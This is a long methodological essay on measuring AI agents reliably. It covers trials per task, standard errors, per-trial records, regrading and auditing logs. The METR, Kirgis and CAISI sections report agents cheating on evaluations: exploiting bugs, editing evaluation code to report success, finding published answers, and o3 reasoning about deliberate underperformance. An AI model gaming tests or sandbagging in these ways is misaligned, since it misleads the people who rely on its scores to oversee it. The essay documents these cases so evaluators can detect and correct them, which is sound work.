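Adding tasks always improves the estimate of generalized accuracy, as long as the extra tasks come from the same population. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* derives the same rule and gives an example with 400 trials, where running 100 tasks 4 times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. The example assumes that B is five times W, a higher ratio than any in the study's own data, but the reduction would still be 65% if B and W were equal.

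With one trial per task, as in the table's last row, the evaluator can't separate B from W and so can't calculate the 2.3 points for benchmark accuracy from the data, even though that value is real. Two trials per task are enough to estimate both B and W.

The rule also assumes that a new task costs nothing except its trials. Someone has to write each task, test its grader and check that it can be solved. If preparing a task costs as much as c trials, the best number of trials per task is

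N = √(c × W / B)

In the worked example with c = 20, that is about 4. An evaluator who has already used every task in an existing benchmark can add data only by repeating tasks.

Comparing two agents also takes fewer trials in total when they are spread over more tasks. For the two agents above, with a correlation of 0.7, detecting a 5-point gap in generalized accuracy with 80% power takes about 310 tasks if each agent runs every task five times, or 1,550 trials per agent. If each agent runs every task once, it takes about 860 tasks but only 860 trials per agent.

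Some purposes still require many trials of each task. An unbiased estimate of pass^20 requires at least 20 trials per task, so an evaluator with 200 trials can test at most 10 tasks. Measuring how often an agent fails at one important task also takes many trials. If a payment agent has a 1% chance of failing at a particular transfer, an evaluator must run that transfer about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. To find an unknown failure that might occur on any task, testing more tasks is better than running more trials of each.

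Diagnosing broken tasks is a third case. Five failures in five trials are weak evidence that a task is broken, but an agent with a 20% chance of passing would fail twenty trials in a row only about 1% of the time. The evaluator can run extra trials on just the suspicious tasks, as long as the average excludes those extra trials.

### The GAIA and FRAMES study

The value of repeats depends on the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that comes from differences between tasks. Going from one trial per task to five lowers the standard error for generalized accuracy by 34% if the correlation is 0.30, but by only 10% if it is 0.77. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* reports both correlations on one benchmark.

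Mustahsan and her co-authors used GAIA and a random 50 of the 824 questions in FRAMES. GAIA's 165 public questions require reasoning and tools and come in three levels of difficulty. FRAMES questions require combining facts from several documents. Most agents answered each question 64 times, and a language model graded the answers.

| Questions | Agent | Accuracy | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
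| GAIA level 1 | GPT-4o with search | 22.7% | 0.56 |
| GAIA level 1 | GPT-5 with search | 62.3% | 0.77 |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-4o with search | 6.6% | 0.30 |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-5 with search | 44.2% | 0.63 |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o with search | 63.5% | 0.74 |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 with search | 77.3% | 0.50 |

The intraclass correlation depends on how much the tasks differ as well as on how much the agent varies. The study therefore seems wrong to treat a higher correlation as a sign of a more consistent agent, and to argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the correlation also rises. On GAIA level 3, the correlation doubled from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but the published variances imply that the within-task variance also doubled, from about 0.04 to 0.09. GPT-4o was more consistent there because it nearly always failed. An agent that passes every task 95% of the time has an intraclass correlation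 of zero, yet most users would call it reliable. Whether a gain is real depends on the standard error of the difference.

The study also recommends more trials than are needed. Its estimates of the correlation fell as trials were added and settled after 8 to 16 trials on GAIA's first two levels and about 32 on the third. Most of that decline occurs because the formula uses the variance of the observed task averages without subtracting the chance error they contain. For GPT-4o on level 1, where the true value is near 0.56, the formula should give about 0.64 with two trials and 0.58 with eight, and the study obtained 0.65 and 0.59. Subtracting the chance error removes most of this bias, so a useful estimate takes far fewer trials, particularly if there are many tasks.

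Its methods section also gives the formula that treats all trials as independent, which would give a standard error of 0.7 points for GPT-4o on level 1. The intervals in the paper's results are much wider and match the correct task-level method, which gives a standard error of 4.3 points.

### One task, 52 runs of each agent

Many users care about one job of their own, not an average over hundreds of tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* studied one such job, in which the agent has to improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. The score is the probability that the improved program ranks a late flight above an on-time one, measured on a million flights the agent never sees. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka combined three scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models and ran each of the six resulting agents 52 times.

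The six average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The median standard deviation between runs of the same agent was larger, at 0.0107. When two scaffolds with the same model were compared on three runs each, the one with the lower true average scored higher in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. Detecting the observed differences between scaffolds would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, by almost the same formula as above.

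A single run of each model can favor the one with the lower average, even when the difference in averages is statistically clear. In one comparison, the larger model raised the average by 0.0091, which is 7.1 standard errors from zero, but someone who ran each model once would have preferred the smaller one 28% of the time.

Repeats were more useful for getting a good program than for ranking agents. Keeping the best of three attempts that obeyed the task's rules raised the median score by 0.0081, almost as much as using the larger model did. Excluding attempts that broke the rules is essential because the ten runs out of 312 that did so, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation, included the seven highest scores.

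Fifty-two runs also provide no evidence about data that none of them covered. On flights from the following year, the programs kept only a third of their improvement, and the larger model's advantage shrank from 0.0091 to 0.0027. The order of the findings stayed the same, but a team that relied on the original figures would have greatly overestimated both the improvement and the advantage.

### Many comparisons at once

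When two agents are equally good, a test at the 5% level still shows a significant difference 5% of the time. Comparing every pair among six equally good agents takes 15 tests, and the chance that at least one shows a significant difference is more than a third.

Holm's method corrects p-values for multiple comparisons. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the smallest by the number of comparisons, the next by one fewer, and so on. No adjusted value may be lower than the one before it. *Identical Runs, Different Results* used the method to test whether a change of model helped some scaffolds more than others. Hermes gained 0.0059 more than OpenCode from one change, with a 95% interval that just excluded zero. After Holm's adjustment for the three pairs of scaffolds, the p-value was 0.095, so the difference was no longer significant.

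The method corrects only for the comparisons that the evaluator counts. Someone who picks out the widest gap in the results and tests only that one has in effect made all the comparisons. The widest observed gap is also usually partly luck, so choosing a sample size to detect a gap that large gives too few runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka advise planning for the smallest difference that would change the decision.

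Comparing results task by task adds even more comparisons. Milletarì and Kundu found that the 95% interval for the change after training excluded zero on 164 of 507 Thinkingbox tasks. If training had changed nothing, about 25 tasks would be expected to reach this threshold by chance, so most of the 164 changes are probably real. In retail, however, only 10 of 98 tasks reached it, and about 5 would be expected to by chance. It would be sensible to rerun a retail task before investigating why it got worse.

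### Looking at results while trials run

Evaluators often watch the scores come in and stop when the difference looks convincing. Suppose two agents are equally good, and the evaluator tests the difference after each fifth of the planned trials and stops at the first p-value below 0.05. The chance of declaring a winner is about 14%, compared with 5% for a single test at the end, because any of the five tests can give a false positive. Stopping this way also overestimates the size of the difference on average, just as stopping at a task's first pass overestimates its pass rate.

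Evaluators can use the same solution as medical researchers running clinical trials, who fix the number of looks at the results in advance and use a stricter significance threshold at each. With five equally spaced looks, a threshold of about 0.016 keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. Stopping early can save many trials when one agent is clearly better. Monitoring for crashes or a broken grader doesn't raise this rate, provided the decision to stop doesn't depend on which agent is ahead.

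### The objection that repetition costs too much

Ten runs cost ten times as much as one. Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem for academic groups like theirs, which used about 3,500 GPU hours to run two models locally, but they argue that poorly informed decisions cost more in the long run. That is plausible for a company choosing an agent for thousands of jobs, but less so for a student testing an idea.

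The cost of running enough trials to separate two agents depends heavily on the model. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, a run with the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash model cost $0.45 with pi and $0.58 with OpenCode at list prices. Separating the two would take 113 runs of each and cost about $116 in total. With the larger GLM-5.3, separating pi from Hermes would take only 39 runs of each but cost about $750. These prices leave out reasoning tokens and any discount for text that the provider has already processed.

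The objection is strongest for generalized accuracy. On a 500-task benchmark with the worked example's variances, one run gives a standard error of 2.2 points and five runs give 1.8. Running five times as many trials for that improvement is hard to justify if new tasks are available. For benchmark accuracy, the same four extra runs lower the standard error from 1.5 points to 0.7. A developer checking small changes to a scaffold may well need that precision.

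An evaluator who can't run all the required trials can still compare the agents task by task, which requires no extra runs, and publish the smallest difference the experiment could have detected. For one run of each agent on SWE-bench Verified, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, that difference is about 6 points. A 2-point gain in such an experiment is a reason to run more trials before adopting the new agent.

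## Keeping a record of every trial and recomputing the figure

Pass^5, the standard errors and the paired comparison of two agents all require the outcomes of single trials, and a reader can't recover those from a published average. With 40 tasks and five trials of each, about 16,000 different tables of pass counts add up to 108 passes, and every one of them gives 54%. Here is the worked example beside a second invented agent:

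| | Worked example | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 passes | 10, 4, 4, 4, 6, 12 | 1, 6, 10, 13, 7, 3 |
| Average success | 54% | 54% |
| pass^5 | 30% | 7.5% |
| Standard error, benchmark accuracy | 2.3 points | 3.4 points |
| Standard error, generalized accuracy | 6.4 points | 3.9 points |

The second agent passes nearly every task sometimes but very few reliably. The tasks are about equally hard for it, so another 40 would probably give a similar score, and the standard error for generalized accuracy is smaller. But most of its outcomes are close to coin flips, so the standard error for these 40 tasks is larger.

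A reader who sees only the 54% also cannot detect a missing task, an arithmetic error, or a crash that the evaluator counted as a failure.

### The fields of the record

A per-trial record has one row for every trial the evaluator started, including those that crashed and those the evaluator later reran.

| Field | Invented entry | Check it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Task and trial number | Task 17, trial 3 | Does every planned trial appear, and only once? |
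| Attempt number and unique identifier | Attempt 2 | Did a rerun replace an earlier result? |
| Versions and settings | Benchmark version, scaffold version, model, temperature, limits | Did all trials test the same agent on the same tasks? |
| Start and end | 14:02 to 14:19 | Do failures bunch together during an outage? |
| Reason for ending | Agent submitted | Which counting rule applies? |
| Tokens used | 412,000 | Did every trial have the same budget? |
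| Submission | A file of code changes | Does regrading give the same verdict? |
| Grader input and verdict | Test version, test output, fail | Did the grader run, and on the right file? |
| Pointer to the trace | File name and location | How did the agent reach its result? |

Some checks combine several fields. If all five trials of a task used exactly the same number of tokens and finished within seconds, they are probably cached copies of one trial.

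Each rerun needs its own row in the record. If the evaluator's program overwrites the first row, nobody can later tell whether the rerun followed a power cut or an ordinary failure. Jarmak's scheme for coding agents treats a retry as a new attempt at the same piece of work, and gives a corrected submission a new identity so that it can't inherit or replace the old verdict.

The record must also have separate fields for the reason a trial ended and the verdict, because an agent can submit work without solving the task. Jarmak reports that one model submitted work in 100% of its trials but solved only 44% of them by an external check. Trials usually end when the agent decides that it has finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*). Refusals need their own value because graders score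 them as failures, though some models decline a task openly and others stop engaging without explanation.

Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision too, since judging models vary, matching rules can be brittle and reference answers change. Jarmak ties each verdict to specific versions of the submission, the checking program and the environment. Without those versions, a recorded failure might mean that the code was wrong or that the tests never ran on it.

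### How existing tools store it

Inspect, UK AISI's open-source evaluation software, already stores most of these fields. In Inspect, a "task" is a whole benchmark, a "sample" is one problem, and an "epoch" is the repeat number, so a sample identifier and an epoch together identify a trial. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the log also holds a unique identifier for each sample run, its start and end times, any error or limit that stopped it, the tokens used and the scores. The top of the file records the settings, the package versions, the version of the evaluation code, and whether that code had uncommitted changes. If someone changes a limit during the evaluation, Inspect records the change with its author and time.

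UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* describes a function that turns these logs into a table with one row per sample, which is nearly a per-trial record. The table can have fewer rows than the number of trials started, because Inspect stores the errors from retried attempts in the final attempt's row. UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that when an evaluator resumes an interrupted evaluation, Inspect writes a new file and reuses the finished samples, so one trial can appear in two files. Inspect matches old and new samples by their identifiers. If the benchmark has no identifiers of its own and the evaluator shuffles the tasks in a way that Inspect doesn't detect, sample 17 may be a different task in each file.

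Storage can be an obstacle with long trials. Each request to the model normally contains the whole conversation so far, so a log that keeps every request in full grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Inspect now stores repeated messages once and compresses the rest, which UK AISI says makes logs of typical agent benchmarks about ten times smaller.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) introduces TRACE for experiments on single components of a scaffold. TRACE records the complete context before each model call and the exact request the program sent. This detail is useful because an agent's instructions come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider, and Kirgis and colleagues warn that it can be hard to reconstruct afterwards what the agent saw. TRACE also turns the researcher's settings into a versioned plan, from which a reader can work out how many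 trials to expect. Hagar's experiment tested six models under ten conditions on five questions, with ten repeats of each combination, so a complete record has 3,000 trials.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard applies one procedure to many agents, and Hagar describes it as standardizing comparisons across models, scaffolds and benchmarks. Public logs make outside research possible. Kirgis and colleagues compiled their list of evaluation faults by reading hundreds of logs from prominent benchmarks and leaderboards. They note that SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench have also begun to release logs with their scores.

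In July 2026, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, proposed an "audit bundle", which they used to check 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks for misleading scores. For each trial, it contains:

- the benchmark's specification, including which resources the agent may use and what should stay hidden from it
- the trace, with pointers to the raw log
- the submitted files
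- the grader's output
- a comparison score, if one exists

The bundle also records the prompt and settings of the language model that audits the trial, every passage it opened and its conclusion. A program rejects any conclusion that cites an event, file or line that isn't in the bundle. A second auditor can therefore retrace the first one's reasoning without running the agent again. But each bundle describes a single trial, and the files that Shao and colleagues list include no plan of all the trials, so the evaluator has to keep that plan separately.

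### Matching planned, started and counted trials

An auditor begins with the plan. Suppose the evaluator in the worked example planned 200 trials and allowed one rerun after an infrastructure error (a fault in the machines or network that the agent did not cause). The record has 223 rows.

Three rows are duplicates, with the same unique identifiers as three others, because the evaluator resumed an interrupted run. The other 220 rows are trials that started. They include 200 original trials and 20 reruns of those that hit an infrastructure error. Eight of the reruns finished and 12 crashed again, which left 188 trials with a graded submission. To bring the total back to 200, the evaluator counted the 12 trials that crashed twice as failures.

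| Rows included | Passes | Rows | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rows | 110 | 223 | 49% |
| Without the 3 duplicates, two of them passes | 108 | 220 | 49% |
| Without the 20 crashes that led to a rerun | 108 | 200 | 54% |
| Also without the 12 second crashes | 108 | 188 | 57% |

Checking the totals is not enough, because one missing trial and one duplicate cancel out. The auditor also has to check that each of the 40 tasks has all five trial numbers and that exactly one attempt at each trial counts towards the score. UK AISI lists separate Inspect fields that help with the totals: the number of samples planned, the number completed without error and, if someone ended the evaluation early, the number actually in the log.

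The next check is whether every rerun followed the rule. For each of the 20 repeated trials, the first attempt should have ended in an infrastructure error. If four of the eight finished reruns had passed after replacing ordinary failures, the score under the evaluator's own rule would be 104 out of 200, or 52%. This check is impossible if the record has only final attempts. Inspect can grade the partial work of a crashed trial, but UK AISI's *Handling Errors* says Inspect grades only the last attempt.

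The settings should then be the same in all 200 rows. A common exception is a limit that somebody raised halfway through because too many trials were timing out. The trials before and after the change measure different agents, and the auditor can compare the two pass rates to see how much the change affected the result.

### Regrading the submissions

The auditor runs the grader again on the 188 stored submissions. If the grader is an ordinary program and the environment is the same version as before, all the verdicts should match the originals. Suppose 186 match and two change from fail to pass. The cause might be a test that fails on certain dates, or a grader that ran out of time on a busy machine. If the new verdicts are right, the score is 110 out of 200, or 55%. If the grader is a judging model, some verdicts will change by chance, so the auditor should regrade several times before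 attributing any one change to a fault.

An evaluator who finds a fault in the grader can often correct the score in the same way, without running the agent again. Kirgis and colleagues cite a bug in HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks, that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research results, underestimated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17% because its grader accepted too narrow a range of answers. Faults can also raise a score. Shao and colleagues found that the benchmark WildClawBench had given full marks to an empty submission. When they regraded it with a validity check, the score fell from 1 to 0. An auditor could have found this fault by listing the sizes of the submitted files.

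If a fault such as a missing tool changed what the agent did, the evaluator needs new trials, because regrading can't recover the submission the agent could have produced without the fault. In the evaluations that Kirgis and colleagues reviewed, tool-use errors accounted for half or more of the failed tasks in some cases, and adding a missing tool frequently raised performance by over 10%.

When trials are regraded, the old scores should stay in the record. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* says that Inspect by default writes a new file and adds the new scores beside the old ones, although the user can choose to replace the old scores. UK AISI also describes a function for correcting scores by hand, which keeps the original score and every later value, each with its author and reason, and then recomputes the average. Regrading other people's logs is risky for auditors because Inspect runs code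 that the log names, and UK AISI advises doing it only with trusted logs. It is safer to obtain the grader from the benchmark's maintainers and run it on an isolated machine.

Finally, the auditor recomputes the published figure and its interval from the verdicts. In this example, the average of the 40 task rates is 54%, with standard errors of 2.3 and 6.4 points. Each of the 200 verdicts can change the figure by half a percentage point, so a published 55% would mean that two trials differ, and the auditor should be able to identify them. When no individual trials explain a difference, the evaluator has often averaged in another way, such as by pooling trials when some tasks had more than others.

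### Counting trials that broke

The 12 trials that crashed twice are among the 92 failures, and how to count them is a matter of judgment. Counting them as failures gives 108 out of 200, or 54%. Dropping them gives 108 out of 188, or 57%. Without the network errors, the agent would have scored between 54%, if it had failed all 12, and 60% (120 out of 200), if it had passed them all.

Dropping crashed trials is fair if the crashes strike at random, but often they don't. A connection that fails every few hours will interrupt more long trials than short ones. Suppose an agent takes a short route through a task half the time and passes 80% of those trials, and otherwise takes a long route and passes 20%. Its true success probability is 50%. If errors crash half of the long trials and none of the short ones, two thirds of the remaining trials took the short route, and the agent passes 60% of the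 remaining trials. Rerunning every crashed trial until it finishes gives the same 60%.

The 57% is also a pooled rate over all the trials. An evaluator who drops the 12 crashes and then averages the task rates could get anything from 54% to 60%, depending on which tasks the crashes occurred in. If the crashes were spread over the ten tasks that the agent never passed, and each task kept at least one valid trial, the rates for those tasks would still be zero and the score would stay at 54%.

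pass^5 is far more sensitive. Six tasks in the worked example had exactly one failure. If six of the crashes were those six failures, and the other six were both failures on three of the tasks with three passes, then the agent might have passed 21 tasks in all five trials instead of 12. pass^5 would be 52.5% instead of 30%. Only the per-trial record can show whether the crashes were on those tasks.

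The confidence interval does not cover uncertainty about how the 12 trials would have ended. For benchmark accuracy, the interval around 54% runs from 49% to 59%. A careful evaluator who doesn't know those outcomes might give a range of about 49% to 65%, from the lower end of that interval to the upper end of an equally wide interval around 60%.

Evaluation software applies a counting rule even if the evaluator has not thought about it. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* distinguishes verdicts from scoring errors, where the grader failed to run or had invalid inputs, and from unscored results, where the grader reached no verdict. An answer in the wrong format counts as wrong and stays in the denominator. A crashed sample also goes into the denominator if Inspect grades its unfinished work as incorrect, although the stored error still marks it as a crash. Two evaluators using the same software with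 different options could therefore publish different scores from identical trials.

If the whole evaluation crashes, Inspect can also record the unfinished trials as errors. UK AISI provides a threshold above which Inspect does not do this, reasoning that a large number of unfinished trials usually results from something like a provider outage and that those trials should be run again.

### How METR counted cheating

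METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 had a harder version of this problem, because the trials in question had finished and the grader had passed them. They affected the model's 50% time horizon, which is a task length measured by the time a skilled human needs. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it is not how long the model runs. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's success on tasks of different lengths and finding where the curve crosses 50%.

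| Trials with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. The estimate depends on two separate decisions, whether a pass's trace shows cheating and how to count the pass if it does. Any cheating that METR did not detect is still counted as a success, even in the first row.

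The counting rule moved the worked example by at most 6 points, but here it changes the result by a factor of more than 20. A time horizon depends heavily on the longest tasks, which are few. With the cheating trials dropped and no trials left for several of those tasks, almost no data constrained the upper end of the curve.

The standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, gives the most usable estimate, but a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, and the trial doesn't show whether it could. The interval of 5 to 40 hours accounts for sampling error but not for this uncertainty. Because the estimate depends so heavily on the counting rule, METR did not base its judgment of the model on any of the three values. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI that the model was not significantly beyond the state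 of the art in software and research tasks.

The 12 crashed trials might really have passed, so counting them as passes gives a best-case score. The third row, which counts cheating as success, is not a best case in the same sense, because a model that extracts the answer from hidden source code has not done the task. That row mainly shows how wrong a score could be if nobody had checked for cheating.

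### What the record cannot prove

Suppose an evaluator runs the whole benchmark five times with one trial per task, keeps the best run, which scored 60%, and deletes the other four logs. The remaining log passes every check even though it was selected for its score. All 40 planned trials finished, regrading confirms the verdicts, and the average is exactly 60%.

An evaluator can also change the log file. UK AISI warns users that whoever wrote a log controls every field in it. Inspect's edit history records corrections by honest people, but someone can still write a new file in which their preferred scores look original.

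Results can also go missing later, when someone decides what to publish. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

*Registration* makes missing trials visible. Before the first trial, the evaluator gives the preregistered plan, including a list of every planned trial, to someone who will date and keep it. Any planned trial missing from the final record then needs an explanation. A versioned plan like the one TRACE produces would be suitable. Registration doesn't help if the evaluator registered the plan after running the trials, or registered five plans in different places and published only one.

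The provider of a hosted model could catch some of this. Inspect stores the identifiers that many providers give to each request and response, and UK AISI mentions that users can cite them to refer a provider to a specific request. A provider willing to help could check whether the requests took place on the stated day and whether the same account had run the same tasks four times the week before. This check is not independent when the model's developer is also the evaluator, and it is not available when an evaluator runs an open-weight model on its own machines.

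*Content hashes* reveal later changes to records. A content hash is a short string that a standard function computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same string. The evaluator hashes every trace and submission, writes these hashes into the per-trial record, then hashes the record itself and publishes that hash on the day the trials end. Anyone who later receives the files can recompute the hashes. If a trace has changed, its hash no longer matches the one in the record, and if someone has changed the record to fit, the record's hash no longer matches the published one. The audit bundle of Shao and colleagues includes hashes of the submitted files.

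A hash shows only that a file has not changed since the hash was published. An evaluator could still edit the traces before then. Publishing the hash quickly, preferably through an automatic step that runs as each trial ends, leaves less time for such edits.

*Independent reruns* test the result itself. If a second team runs 200 new trials of the same agent on the same tasks, the two scores will differ by chance, and the standard error of that difference is 3.3 points. A score of 50% would be compatible with the original 54%, but 44% would suggest that the teams had tested different agents or that one of the records contained an error. The teams would then have to compare their settings row by row.

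Reruns, however, are surprisingly poor at detecting selection. The selected run scored 60% on only 40 trials, so its standard error is 5.2 points. A rerun with 200 trials would give about 54%. The 6-point gap is barely more than one standard error, so the first team could attribute it to chance. If the team had registered a plan for five runs, readers would have seen at once that four were missing. Registration and reruns therefore complement each other, but an evaluator who can do only one should probably register, since it takes almost no effort.

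### Why an exact rerun is often impossible

New trials can confirm an average, but they may not reproduce every trace exactly, because rounding and server load can change which token comes next even with the same model and settings. With hosted models, a bigger problem is that the provider can update a model without changing its name, or retire it.

For this reason, TRACE records both the model name the researcher requested and the name the provider reported. If the reported name changes halfway through the trials, the researcher knows that something changed. The model may also change without a change in the reported name, so Hagar lets researchers run trials in random order. An unnoticed update then affects all conditions of an experiment about equally and is less likely to look like an effect of one of them. Random order also helps when comparing two agents. If all of one agent's trials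 came before the update and all of the other's came after it, the comparison would mix the effect of the update with the difference between the agents.

According to UK AISI, Inspect can export an evaluation's complete configuration to a file and start a new evaluation from it. The new evaluation uses the same settings, but the model may have changed since the original log was produced. With an open-weight model, the evaluator can rule out such a change by keeping the model file and its hash, which leaves only the variation between trials.

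Parts of a trial can still be repeated exactly. Regrading needs no model unless the grader is one. TRACE can also replace the model with predetermined responses, which Hagar offers as a way to run an experiment offline. An auditor could use this feature to feed the replies from a stored trace back through the scaffold and the environment, and check that each tool call returns what it did the first time. A mismatch would mean that the environment had changed or the trace had been altered. Nobody can test whether the model would write the same replies again once the provider has retired it.

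## Reading the traces and correcting the figure

The 54% figure may misstate what the agent can do even after an auditor has matched every row of the record to the plan, regraded the submissions and recomputed the figure. The agent may have passed a trial by finding the answer online, or because the grader accepts work that doesn't solve the task. It may have failed because a tool was broken or the answer key was wrong. Regrading with the same grader and key won't reveal these errors, so someone has to read the traces.

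### What a grade can hide

Kirgis and colleagues compared the faults they found in public logs with reports from METR, UK AISI, CAISI (the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST) and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. They sorted the problems by the inference each one undermines: that a score reflects the agent's capability, that the capability carries over to real use, or that a capable agent will act safely.

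| Effect | Kind of problem | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Score too high | Looking up the benchmark | Web agents found the benchmark's dataset online and copied answers |
| Score too high | Shortcuts | An agent "reproduced" a figure from a scientific paper without running the analysis |
| Score too high | Interfering with the evaluation | Agents changed evaluation code so that it reported success |
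| Score too low | Deliberate underperformance | OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer science questions incorrectly |
| Score too low | Barriers in the environment | Installing missing software packages raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% |
| Score too low | Grading and prompt conflicts | A benchmark asked agents to abstain while the scaffold encouraged them to return as much as possible |
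| Score too low | Refusals | Models refused cybersecurity tasks or quietly stopped working on them |
| May not carry over | Scaffold limits | Developers tune models for their own scaffolds, so a failure in an open-source one may not recur there |
| May not carry over | Limited resources | Results on cybersecurity tasks kept improving up to 50 million tokens |
| May not carry over | Persistent obstacles | Pop-ups and CAPTCHAs held agents back on web tasks |
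| May not carry over | Hidden progress | Agents wrote useful tests for scientific code, but their final scores barely reflected it |
| May not carry over | Quality beyond correctness | Maintainers would not have accepted about half of the passing SWE-bench repairs |
| Unsafe conduct | Costly actions | Agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount |
| Unsafe conduct | Broken constraints | Web agents violated policies on when they needed the user's input |
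| Unsafe conduct | Dangerous reasoning | o3 considered underperforming on a test, then answered honestly |

The figure needs correcting only for problems that make the score too high or too low. A repair that maintainers would reject still passes under the benchmark's rule, so it doesn't require a correction. Whether a score is too high or too low also depends on what it is claimed to measure. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, a tight token budget makes a score too low only if the score is meant to measure general ability.

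*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a case study by UK AISI researchers, covers refusals and faults in tool use. In a safety evaluation, counting a refusal as a failure can make a model look unable to do a dangerous task when it only refused.

### CAISI's search for cheating

In late 2025, CAISI published the results of a search through evaluation logs it had collected for other purposes. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how evaluators implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. They distinguish solution contamination, where the model gets information that improperly reveals the solution, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the scoring system without doing the intended task.

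| Benchmark | What agents did | Share of logs with a pass due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Found published answers or walkthroughs | At least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Satisfied the tests without a real repair | At least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Caused the required effect without exploiting the named vulnerability | At least 4.8% |

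The shares are lower bounds because people confirmed each case, but the search tool may have missed others. They are also averages over several models, which can hide a larger effect on one of them. CAISI ran five models once each on 498 SWE-bench tasks and found five passes that satisfied the tests without a real repair. All five were by OpenAI's o4-mini. They left the other four models' scores unchanged but raised o4-mini's by about 1 percentage point, which could decide a close comparison.

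On CVE-Bench, several models exploited gaps in the same few of 15 tasks. Attempts were far more common than successes. CAISI checked 14 models for guessing on Cybench, and all of them tried to guess the secret answer to at least one puzzle, but none succeeded. Failed attempts don't inflate the score, but they may worry someone who plans to run the agent unsupervised.

The instructions were partly at fault. CAISI had not told models that they couldn't look up Cybench answers, and it had run SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. Under Hamin and Edelman's definition, a pass can therefore count as cheating even if the agent broke no rule it was given.

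### Faulty tasks in τ-bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues also applied trace reading to the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. They used results from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all run in the same simple scaffold. To find suspect tasks, they looked for tasks with success rates below 5% across all agents and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. The second pattern can signal a faulty answer key, because an agent that follows the airline's policy closely will fail a task whose answer key breaks that policy.

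The researchers used these tasks to write a rubric for judging failed trials. The criteria are whether the agent obeyed the written policy, whether it reasonably did what the customer asked, and whether the answer key, the database or unclear instructions explain the failure. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the rubric as judges, and the researchers then checked the tasks by hand.

Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected actions conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions, including one that mentioned a "wasted" certificate without defining it. The other eight had database or grading errors, such as a cabin-upgrade tool that changed only the price. When they removed all 25, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

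The count of 25 depends on who checks the tasks. A team at Amazon had independently checked the same tasks and flagged 24, including 20 of the 25. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 12 that the researchers considered sound, and Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including nine that they considered sound. An evaluator who relied on either model alone would have removed about two thirds of the benchmark.

The traces also revealed differences that pass^5 did not. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into an improper refund, credit or upgrade about four times as often. A company choosing between them would want to know this, because real customers will also press the agent to break the policy.

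### Whether capability really doubled

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the original benchmark hid about half of the agents' capability. The arithmetic allows a less dramatic reading. If 50 tasks average 20.8% and the 25 that remain average 40.0%, the 25 removed tasks averaged

2 × 20.8 − 40.0 = 1.6%

Removing any 25 tasks with a pass^5 near zero would have doubled the average, whether the tasks were broken or just hard. The researchers also used the low success rates to help decide which tasks to suspect.

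The claim of hidden capability holds only if agents would have passed repaired versions of the 25 faulty tasks about as consistently as they passed the rest. Pass^5 on the full benchmark would be 20% if they failed all the repaired tasks, and 70% if they passed all of them every time. The repaired tasks may well be harder than average, because complicated policy exceptions can confuse both the people who write the answer key and the agents that apply the policy. The 40.0% is a reasonable estimate for the remaining 25 tasks, but measuring how much capability the faults hid would require repairing the faulty tasks and running new trials.

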